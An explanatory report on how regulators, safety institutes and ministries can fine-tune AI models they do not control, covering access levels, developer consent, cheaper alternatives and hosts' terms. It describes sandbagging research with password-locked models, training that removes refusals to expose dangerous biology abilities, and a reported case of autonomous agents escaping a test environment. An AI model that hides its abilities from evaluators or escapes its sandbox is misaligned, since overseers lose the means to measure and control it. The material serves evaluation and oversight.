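# How public bodies can fine-tune AI models they do not control

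## What it means to fine-tune a model without the developer's consent

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model on a smaller set of examples or rewards to change how it behaves. The developer, the company or group that trained the model, normally decides who may do this. Public bodies (regulators, safety institutes, ministries, agencies, courts and public research institutes acting under public law) sometimes want to fine-tune a model they did not develop. A safety institute may want to find out what a model can do once it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A ministry may want a model that answers questions about the country's laws accurately and writes its language well. Either body would need access to the model and the right to change it.

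### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to correct the model's mistakes. The weights store what the model has learned. Someone who has a copy of them, along with suitable software and enough computing hardware, can run the model and continue training it.

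Developers train AI models in two main stages. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for use, which takes less computing but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, can be far cheaper, so a public body that could never afford to develop such a system may well be able to afford to fine-tune one. The same report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with stronger models.

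The methods fall mainly into two families, as the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects questions with good answers and the model learns to imitate the answers. A tax authority, for example, could use several thousand taxpayers' questions, each with the reply that an experienced official wrote. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data went into post-training, gives the quantity that the training makes as small as possible:

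$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i} \log P_w\big(a_{i,k} \mid x_i, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,k-1}\big)$$

Here *M* is the number of examples in the dataset. Example *i* pairs a question *x* with a target answer *a*, which is split into *K* tokens (words or pieces of words) numbered by *k*. The model's weights are *w*, and *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the answer, given the question and the answer so far. *L* falls as those probabilities rise. In the tax example, training changes the weights until the model is likely to write the official's reply.

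In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the trainer rewards the good ones and penalises the bad, so the trainer doesn't need to supply example answers. The same tax authority could have the model calculate thousands of tax bills and reward it each time its figure matched the correct one. Rewards can also come from people's judgements, which suits tasks with no single right answer. This method takes a lot of trial and error, because without worked examples the model has to find good answers by chance before anyone can reward them.

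Either method can change all of the model's weights or train only an adapter, a small set of added weights that alters the model's behaviour without changing the original weights.

### Who holds the weights

Besides the developer and the public body, the host and the users also matter. The host runs the computers that hold the weights. The users rely on the model, and a change to a version they share would affect all of them.

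One organisation can play several of these roles. A developer that serves its chatbot from its own data centre is also the host. On Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, the developer and the host are different organisations. According to AWS's *Data protection*, part of the Bedrock documentation, Amazon copies each developer's software for running and training the model into accounts that Amazon operates and the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts. The developer doesn't control the machines, so its agreements with Amazon determine what Amazon may do with the model. A state can also run its own service. OECD's *Albert API* (2026) describes how the French government offers ministries a selection of AI models through a single interface.

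Outsiders can use a hosted model only through the host's interface, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and host it themselves. Two tests by government institutes in July 2026 show this difference, although neither involved fine-tuning.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the weights from the sharing platform Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud-based servers, without using Z.ai's interface. They chose which numerical format of the model to run and checked their setup by reproducing the developer's published scores on two benchmarks. CAISI had to use cloud services to access the closed American models in the same comparison. For the capability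 tests, it used versions of those models that had some safeguards switched off and were not available to the public.

The other test was of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which had put it online on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published their first results on July 23. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led the two agencies to run only a selection of their tests. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

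Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Platforms can remove the model from their sites, but the copies people have already downloaded remain.

### How deep access goes

Three terms, borrowed from security and software testing, describe how far into a model an outsider can reach:

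- Black-box access lets the outsider send inputs and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities behind each word.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights.

Researchers disagree about where fine-tuning belongs on this scale. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts it as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning on the outsider's own data as grey-box access, and reserves white-box for outsiders who can also write the formula that the training minimises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places custom fine-tuning off the scale, grouping it with source code and training data as "outside-the-box" access. A contract or statute that promised "grey-box access" would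 therefore have to mention fine-tuning by name to make clear whether the public body could do it.

The 2024 paper also describes an intermediate arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. A public body could fine-tune the model this way without holding a copy, but it would still need the host to build the interface and keep it running.

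### Three aims

What a public body needs depends on who is going to use the result.

A test copy is a separately tuned copy used only for evaluation. Its usual purpose is elicitation, which means finding the most a model can do, including abilities it does not show when simply asked. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and the developer Anthropic. A model is "sandbagging" when it conceals its true abilities in a test. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to identify the sandbagging models. It classified one of the five correctly without any training, and two when it could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance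 of every sandbagging model, but detection remained hard because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. The sandbagging models all came from one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities of its own accord.

Developers also make test copies. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained internal versions of the larger one to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology, chemistry and hacking. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even these versions stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability, and that OpenAI did not release them.

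A government-use version serves the public body's own staff or services. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council started the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) in April 2023 as one such version. Its team trains existing open-weight models on Taiwanese texts so that they get facts about Taiwan right. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the team needed four days to build on it, according to AI Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system set to benefit all sectors* (2024). TAIDE has since published versions based on Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 3. OCAC News reports that government, industry and universities have built farming, healthcare and manufacturing applications on TAIDE.

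Tuning a copy of a model does not change the public service model, the version that the developer's ordinary customers use. When a customer tunes a model on Bedrock, for instance, AWS creates a private copy for that customer, and everyone else keeps using the original. A public body that wants the shared version to behave differently therefore has to get the developer, or whoever hosts that version, to change it. The nearest case is an order that withdrew models from service but did not change how they behaved. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its two most advanced models out of service until July 1, which is part of the background to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

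### Four situations of consent

Developers usually consent to some kinds of access and not others. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access into what the developer shares, what people may do with it, and which people may do so. For example, a developer can let everyone query a model, let paying customers fine-tune it, and let nobody see the weights. "Without the developer's consent" can therefore mean four different things.

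A developer that releases a model under an open licence consents in advance to fine-tuning by anyone who follows the licence's conditions, even if it does not know who they are or dislikes their project. Those conditions can be significant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the licences for Meta's Llama models restrictive, which is one reason it does not treat those models as open source.

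A developer can consent by contract to fine-tuning by a particular customer on particular terms. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a standard service, in which the customer sends training data through an interface and never receives the weights. The report's example is OpenAI's GPT-5. A government can also negotiate for more than the standard terms offer.

The law can override a developer's refusal. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models (those able to do a wide range of tasks) to evaluate them, and the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with compulsion in their 2026 dispute. Legal power to inspect a model does not automatically include power to train it. Even where the law covers training, someone who holds the weights has to hand them over or run the training.

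Finally, the developer may refuse when the public body has no power to insist. Outside access to the leading models is then at the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes, and is often limited to black-box queries. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats this as the typical position of an outside regulator that arrives after an incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how narrow such access can be. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The researchers were not a public body, but a regulator without legal powers would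 have had no stronger claim to access.

Strictly speaking, only a legal override allows fine-tuning without the developer's consent. A developer that grants a licence or signs a contract has consented, even if reluctantly. If the developer refuses and no law overrides its refusal, the public body cannot lawfully fine-tune the model. The table matches each situation to the three aims.

| Situation | Test copy | Government-use version | Public service model |
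|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Possible now, within the licence | Possible now, within the licence; TAIDE is an example | Out of reach: the licence covers copies, not the developer's own service |
| Contract | Possible if the terms allow both the tuning and the testing | Possible if the terms allow it, usually as a private copy at the host | Only if the developer agrees to change its own product |
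| Refusal overridden by law | Depends on whether the power covers training as well as access | Threatened in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Would need a power to order changes; the withdrawal of June 2026 is the nearest case |
| Refusal, and no legal power | No; only such outside testing as the developer allows | No; the public body must use another model | No; the public body can only ask |

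## Deciding whether the task needs fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a demanding way for a public body to change what it gets from a model. The body needs good training data, a right to train, and either the weights or a host willing to run the job. The training can also do damage: Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, warn that adapting a model to a task or a preferred style can compromise its safety. Cheaper means are therefore worth trying first:

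- Prompting means putting better instructions, often with worked examples, into the text that the model receives with each question.
- Retrieval adds a search step, in which software looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and pastes them into the prompt.
- A version without refusals, which developers call "helpful-only", answers requests that the public version turns down. A developer can also switch off the filters that run around a model.

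A public body can use prompting and retrieval on any model it is allowed to query. For a hosted model, only the developer can supply a version without refusals, but it can do so without handing over the weights. How much these options help depends on why the body wants to fine-tune.

### Abilities that a model hides or withholds

If a safety institute asks a model a hundred hard questions and gets poor answers, it has learned only that its prompts did not work. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Testers who don't know a prompt that works will miss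 the ability. A good score therefore proves that the model has the ability, but a bad score is weak evidence that it doesn't, since nobody can try every prompt.

To see whether training closes this gap, the team built password-locked models, whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained a capable model on two sets of examples together:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

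Here *x* is a problem and *y* is the answer the model learns to give. A weak model, π^weak, wrote the answers in the first set, and a strong model, π^strong, wrote those in the second, where a password (*pwd*) surrounds each problem. The researchers then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

Supervised fine-tuning needed very little data. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others as well, even when each had its own password. Examples written by a weaker model were less useful. With them, the locked model outperformed the weaker model but did not recover its full performance. An institute whose experts cannot write excellent answers would have the same problem.

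Reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. It recovered most of the ability to write code but did worse on maths, where the locked model produced so few correct solutions that the trainers had little to reward.

The researchers had locked these small models on purpose, and they caution that abilities missing for other reasons may be harder to bring out. Later experiments still point the same way. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and co-authors, 2025) tested prompting with examples, training against refusals and supervised fine-tuning on locked models. Methods based on fine-tuning generally worked best, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). In their own experiments, Jang and colleagues found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could keep an ability hidden throughout that training, but supervised training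 on correct examples quickly recovered it.

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, in which testers looked for sandbagging models among five candidates, was closer to a real evaluation. Taylor and colleagues gave the testers 160 person-hours for the phase without training. The testers read transcripts, examined the models' internal activity, and tried prompts with worked examples and sixteen other instructions, including Bible verses. Prompting misled them because some honest models improved more than Cedar, a sandbagger trained to imitate a weaker model on a broad range of tasks, and they ended the phase confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

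In the second phase, the testers had 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. A single worked example tended to improve Cedar most on the tasks where it had been underperforming most. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the testers ran out of time before they could train it on those. When the researchers did that training afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its hacking, so an institute that suspects a model is underperforming on a particular task should train it on examples of that task.

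In the same game, the testers trained the models to stop refusing, and no sandbagging model improved. Earlier studies reported success with this kind of training, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used material much closer to the test tasks. A model that quietly gives wrong answers is not refusing anything, so a developer's helpful-only version, which does not refuse requests, may underperform just as the ordinary one does.

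In all of these experiments, researchers had planted the behaviour. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead studied the political censorship that Chinese developers train into their open-weight models. These models sometimes answer correctly on censored subjects, which shows that the knowledge is still there. The team wrote 90 test questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. They asked the censored models each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

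The smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. Those examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model cannot have learned the facts from them.

Prompting also worked well here, though no method removed every falsehood. When the researchers put 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions into the prompt, both models became more truthful, as did three much larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers didn't fine-tune the larger models because of their size, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning would have made them more truthful than prompting did.

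Prompting with examples is therefore a sensible start, and it may be enough when a model withholds knowledge only weakly. Fine-tuning is most justified when an institute intends to act on a low score, for instance by telling a minister that a model cannot help with a cyberattack. A low score from prompting alone can be falsely reassuring, as it was in the prompting phase of the auditing game.

### What others could make of a model

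A regulator may worry more about what somebody else could turn a model into than about the model as released. The refusals of a released open-weight model are poor evidence of this, because people can remove such safeguards "quickly and cheaply", according to the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI accepted that a serious assessment of its own gpt-oss models has to cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them, including by fine-tuning.

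*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made its dangerous test copies of gpt-oss. The team assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train the model further but not build a similar one from scratch. It made the copies mainly with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

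Biology scores rose substantially. On one set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version passed the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Compared with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold, it scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others.

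Tuning hardly helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level contest problems rose by less than the margin of error, and no model, tuned or not, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general errors, such as wasting time on slow commands or misusing tools.

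Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and to its web browser. A version without refusals, connected to a search tool, would probably have shown much of the same danger, although the team had also trained the model to use its browser better. If the model is hosted, its developer can supply such a version to a public body. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. CAISI likewise compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards had been disabled.

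Charnock and colleagues agree that versions without refusals help evaluators estimate the upper bound of a dangerous ability, but they add that evaluators who can only sample a model's answers cannot reach high confidence. Such versions also do not show what further training would add. How much that matters depends on who can train the model. If a developer keeps the weights and sells no fine-tuning service, outsiders would have to steal the model before they could train it. Once the weights are public, anyone with the money can try, and evaluators can directly measure the effect of further training only by fine-tuning a test copy.

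Even then, "worst case" means the worst that one team managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple. They did not tune the rival open-weight models in the comparison, so they underestimated what those models could do. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. A public body that repeated the exercise would not have that conflict of interest, but if its budget were much smaller, it would have to present its result as a lower bound. It would also need to repeat the work for new models, because scores for gpt-oss, which dates from August 2025, are a poor guide to the open-weight models of late 2026.

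### Fitting a model to a language, a law or a public service

Retrieval is usually a better choice than fine-tuning for facts that change, even for a body that already has the model's weights. For example, a benefits agency may want a model to answer questions about eligibility rules, which change, sometimes several times a year. With retrieval, the agency replaces the old document and the next answer can draw on the new one. Staff can also check the passage the model used. A model that learned the old rule in training may keep repeating it until someone retrains it.

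Retrieval fails when the search step misses the right passage, or when the model finds the passage but misapplies it. Fine-tuning the model won't fix the search, though better indexing may. Fine-tuning may help when the model misapplies the passage, if the agency can supply enough cases in which an experienced official applied the rule correctly.

An agency can usually get the tone and format it wants through prompting. If it needs a letter, for example, it can describe the letter and include two or three good ones. But the instructions and examples take up space in every prompt, and the agency pays to process them each time. For a service that handles millions of similar requests, it may be cheaper to train the format into the model once.

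The best reason to fine-tune a model is that it writes a country's language badly. Documents pasted into the prompt can supply vocabulary and facts but will not reliably make the model fluent. The TAIDE team in Taiwan trains open-weight models on local texts for related reasons. Such work is much larger than the elicitation experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues, who needed only a handful of examples because their models could already do the tasks. They treat very large training runs that teach new abilities separately. A few dozen examples are therefore unlikely to teach a model a language it barely knows.

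Before it trains anything, the ministry also needs a specific goal it can measure. Vishnubhotla and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada criticise earlier researchers for choosing training settings almost at random, which made it hard to tell how tuning had affected safety. In their own tests, some tuned models gave incoherent answers to dangerous requests, and automated graders judged those answers unreliably. Whether a model was judged safe could depend on the benchmark or grader used. If a ministry tunes for fluency and checks only fluency, it may give the public a less safe model without noticing.

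### Correcting harmful behaviour

Suppose a ministry uses one of the censored Chinese models because it is cheap and runs on the ministry's own machines. Adding examples to the prompt would make the model's answers on political subjects more truthful, as it did in the experiments above. Without any training, the ministry could also have the model check its own answers and withhold those that fail. Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to judge the accuracy of their own replies, presenting each reply as if another model had written it. The models detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did.

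Fine-tuning makes more sense when the ministry cannot control the prompt. If it passes the weights on to schools or municipalities, they may run the model without the ministry's instructions, but the fine-tuning will still be in the weights. The ministry would need to choose the training data carefully, though. In the same study, training one of the models on an ordinary set of chat examples made it more truthful, while training it on the same questions with answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, made it less truthful. Even the best method left some falsehoods, so the ministry would still need to screen the tuned model's answers.

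Prompting a model and tuning a copy of it can both support a request that the developer fix it, though neither changes the model the public uses. If a chatbot with millions of users gives dangerous medical advice, a regulator can use prompts to document the problem. Tuning a test copy might then show that a correction is feasible and how much it weakens the model's other abilities.

### What a public body could ask for instead

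A developer that refuses to allow training may agree to something else. Goyal and colleagues studied how far an auditor can make up for limited access by sending the model more queries or using more computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a probe, a separate small network that did the auditor's job. They varied the number of queries it could learn from, its size, and how much of the audited model it could see, from the final answers alone to the activity of the inner layers.

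The study did not test fine-tuning, since its probes only observed the audited models without training them further. It leaves access to weights for future work. It bears on the decision to fine-tune only indirectly, by showing when examining a model's internals is more useful than asking it another thousand questions.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

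$$\Delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\big|$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's prediction for person *x*, and *A* is the person's group. In tests on small classifiers, deeper access reduced the error of the estimate by 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. The small benefit of deeper access is unsurprising, since the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which an auditor can already see.

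Access mattered far more when the task was to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the chance that a probe would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes with access only to the final prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing. Access to the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, and access to the last inner layer raised it by another 0.06. Queries beyond about 100 per model made little difference.

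The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to the inner layer closest to the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Probes with access to one inner layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts, slightly better than the 0.90 that probes without it scored with 3,000. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had learned from, but only 0.67 on other types.

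A body that wants to measure discrimination should therefore seek more queries before it seeks access to the model's internals. One that suspects deception may gain a good deal from access to a single inner layer. Neither should assume that training access has the same diminishing returns, because training changes what a model does, while a probe only changes what the auditor can see. The auditing game allowed a rough comparison of probes and training. Probes of internal activity picked out Cedar before any training, but they also raised false alarms, and the testers did not trust them enough to act on the results. The testers changed their minds about Cedar only after they had trained it.

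### Five questions to settle first

1. Whose version has to change? If it is the public service model, the body needs the developer's agreement or a legal power to order the change. The remaining questions apply to a test copy or a government-use version.

2. What test does the model fail now? The body should write the test and set the pass mark before it tries any remedy. A service needs a sample of real cases, and a safety evaluation needs the exact task that causes concern.

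3. Do the cheaper means work? Prompts with examples come first, then retrieval if the model lacks facts. For dangerous abilities, the body should ask for a version without refusals and give it the tools that an attacker would have. If a service passes its test, the body can stop there. It can also stop if a dangerous ability shows up, since the question is then answered.

4. If a dangerous ability does not show up, how much depends on that result? When the weights are public, or when officials will rely on the low score to let a model into use, the body has good reason to tune a test copy on the task itself. It will then have to tell an ability that the training revealed from one that the training taught.

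5. Can the body supply good examples, or a dependable way to score answers, and afford to test the tuned model for safety afterwards? If it can't, it will learn little from a tuned copy and should not put a tuned version into service. It would do better to ask for more queries or a view of the inner layers, or to have the developer run the training on the body's own test and share the full results.

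## What the terms for hosted models allow and forbid

A public body that needs to fine-tune a hosted model can first try to buy fine-tuning as an ordinary customer. Several companies sell it, but by December 2026 most of the models they offered were old or small, and OpenAI was closing its service.

### Which models customers can still tune

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, listed the fine-tuning services each developer offered. OpenAI sold supervised fine-tuning of three versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Google sold supervised fine-tuning of five Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best. Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's Bedrock.

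OpenAI has since closed fine-tuning to most customers. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also excluded past customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. The models they have already tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is on January 14, 2027.

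The table lists September 2026 prices from OpenAI's *Pricing* and the shutdown dates OpenAI has announced, some of them in its *Deprecations*. Prices are in US dollars per million tokens, except for o4-mini's training price.

| Model | Training | Use after tuning (input / output) | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 3 / 12 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 0.80 / 3.20 | January 14, 2027 |
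| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.50 | 0.20 / 0.80 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 3.75 / 15 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 0.30 / 1.20 | January 14, 2027 |
| o4-mini | 100 per hour | 4 / 16 | October 23, 2026 |

These prices would deter few public bodies. Suppose a tax authority has 5,000 questions with example replies, at 500 tokens per pair. One pass through that data on GPT-4.1 would cost 62.50 dollars. The tuned model would cost 50% more to use than the ordinary GPT-4.1.

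The admission rules are the main obstacle. A safety institute that had never tuned an OpenAI model before May 2026 cannot start now. A ministry that relies on a tuned GPT-4.1 has to replace it by mid-January, when OpenAI will shut it down. OpenAI announced the shutdown on October 14, giving three months' notice instead of its usual minimum of six for generally available models.

Microsoft sells many of the same models through its cloud service Foundry and sets its own end dates. Under its June 2026 schedule, new customers would no longer be able to train GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini from October 2026. Existing customers could go on training them until at least April 2027 and use the tuned models until October 2027. A ministry that had tuned GPT-4.1 through Microsoft could therefore keep its version running nine months longer than one that had used OpenAI directly.

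Microsoft moved reinforcement learning on GPT-5, a newer model, out of preview in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), though each customer still needs Microsoft's approval. GPT-5 itself is due to retire in February 2027 under the June schedule.

The available training methods differ by model. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, customers could tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with supervised examples or with direct preference optimisation, in which the trainer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one. For o4-mini and GPT-5, Microsoft listed only reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a poor fit for a safety institute looking for hidden abilities, because supervised training on correct examples was more dependable in the experiments with password-locked models. Foundry also rejects jobs with fewer than ten examples, so an institute could not submit just the single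 worked example that unlocked the sandbagging models in the auditing game.

A government customer would also have to check where its data goes. Microsoft guarantees only on its standard tier that data stays in the chosen region. On the cheaper "global" tier, it copies the data and the weights to wherever it has spare capacity.

Amazon mainly lets customers tune its own models. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several Nova models, and in June 2026 AWS still listed Claude 3 Haiku as well. Newer Claude models are harder to tune. Microsoft, for example, sells several of them through Foundry, but its May 2026 list of tunable models included none of them.

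AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists one Nova model and two open-weight models that customers can tune with reinforcement learning. The open-weight models are OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. SageMaker, another Amazon AI service, added managed training for twelve more open-weight models in March, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). A public body can also tune open-weight models on its own machines, under their licences.

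Google has kept its fine-tuning service open, but it was slow to add new models. Google Cloud offers supervised fine-tuning on text, images, audio, video and documents, for tasks such as classification and summarising. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer's post on Google's forum in April 2026, asked how to plan for the shutdown of Gemini 2.5 Pro when no Gemini 3 model was yet tunable. By mid-June Google's documentation included Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026). The headline suggests a 3.5 Pro model, but the only Pro model in the article's summary was the older 2.5 Pro.

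Microsoft is moving towards giving customers more control, though only over models it developed itself. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* described the company's Frontier Tuning service as a way to get a model "trained on your data, within your environment, controlled by you". By December Microsoft was also advertising "MAI Licensed Weights", at first only to customers who work with it directly. The customers in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Frontier Tuning* are companies. AT&T, for example, reports that its tuned version of a small Microsoft model outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at standard analysis of its 5G network, for a fiftieth of the cost. This is a testimonial on a sales page, but it fits the general case for tuning a small model to do one narrow job.

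A ministry that wants a version for government use can therefore still find a model to tune, because it can choose among models and may not need the best one. But a safety institute that wants to know what a developer's newest model can do after further training has to tune that model, because it cannot find out by tuning an older one from the same company.

### What the terms stop a customer from doing

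A customer that can still train a hosted model must follow the host's terms. OpenAI's terms are a useful example because the company publishes versions for different kinds of customer.

The broadest limit is in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, which let customers use its programming interface only "in accordance with the applicable documentation". This rule does not mention training, but it restricts customers to the functions that OpenAI chooses to offer. Because the documentation now closes fine-tuning to newcomers, OpenAI needs no separate ban to exclude a regulator that wants to start. Some OpenAI products include software that customers install on their own machines, which they may not modify except where an open-source licence allows it.

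These service terms also override a customer's main agreement when the two conflict. A government that negotiates a right to fine-tune would have to make sure its contract takes precedence over them.

OpenAI lets users build customised versions of ChatGPT, which it calls GPTs. The user supplies only instructions, files and connections to other software. A ministry might mistake this for fine-tuning, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

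#### Misuse rules and safety checks

Customers must also follow OpenAI's usage policies, which list prohibited uses of its models. OpenAI's *Education terms* add that users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". A public research institute that bought access on those terms would not be allowed to trick the model into answering dangerous questions, even to test how easily a criminal could do it. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing such questions would break the same rule.

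Hosts check the training as well. When a customer pauses a job on Foundry, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it releases the partly trained model for use. The Future of Life Institute's list also recorded safety measures around the tuning of Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini. Such checks make sense for a service with thousands of customers, some of whom may want a model that helps with crime. But they hinder a public institute that wants to make dangerous copies of a model for testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The institute would need an exemption from the host, which an ordinary customer cannot demand.

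A ministry with a harmless purpose is more likely to have trouble with its data than with its purpose. OpenAI promises to cover customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, but not if the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files behind that output. A ministry that fine-tuned a model on newspaper articles in the national language, to improve the model's output in that language, would need to clear the rights first or carry the risk itself.

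#### Copying the model

A public body that cannot train a hosted model could try to imitate it by sending it many thousands of questions and training an open-weight model on the answers. It could then tune that copy freely. OpenAI's *Business terms*, as they stood in June 2026, forbid customers to "engage in model extraction or stealing attacks" or to try to discover the service's underlying components. The education terms also ban collecting output automatically, which such a project could hardly avoid.

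US agencies have had to accept the same ban, which was in the terms under which the reseller Carahsoft offered OpenAI's services through a government purchasing schedule in late 2024. The terms make an exception where the ban is "contrary to applicable law". That exception could help an agency only if its statute entitles it to examine a model's inner workings.

The ban may matter little to a safety institute. An imitation is trained on the original model's answers, so it would tend to miss abilities that those answers don't show. Fine-tuning the imitation would then reveal more about the open-weight model it was built from than about the hosted one.

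#### Building another model with the answers

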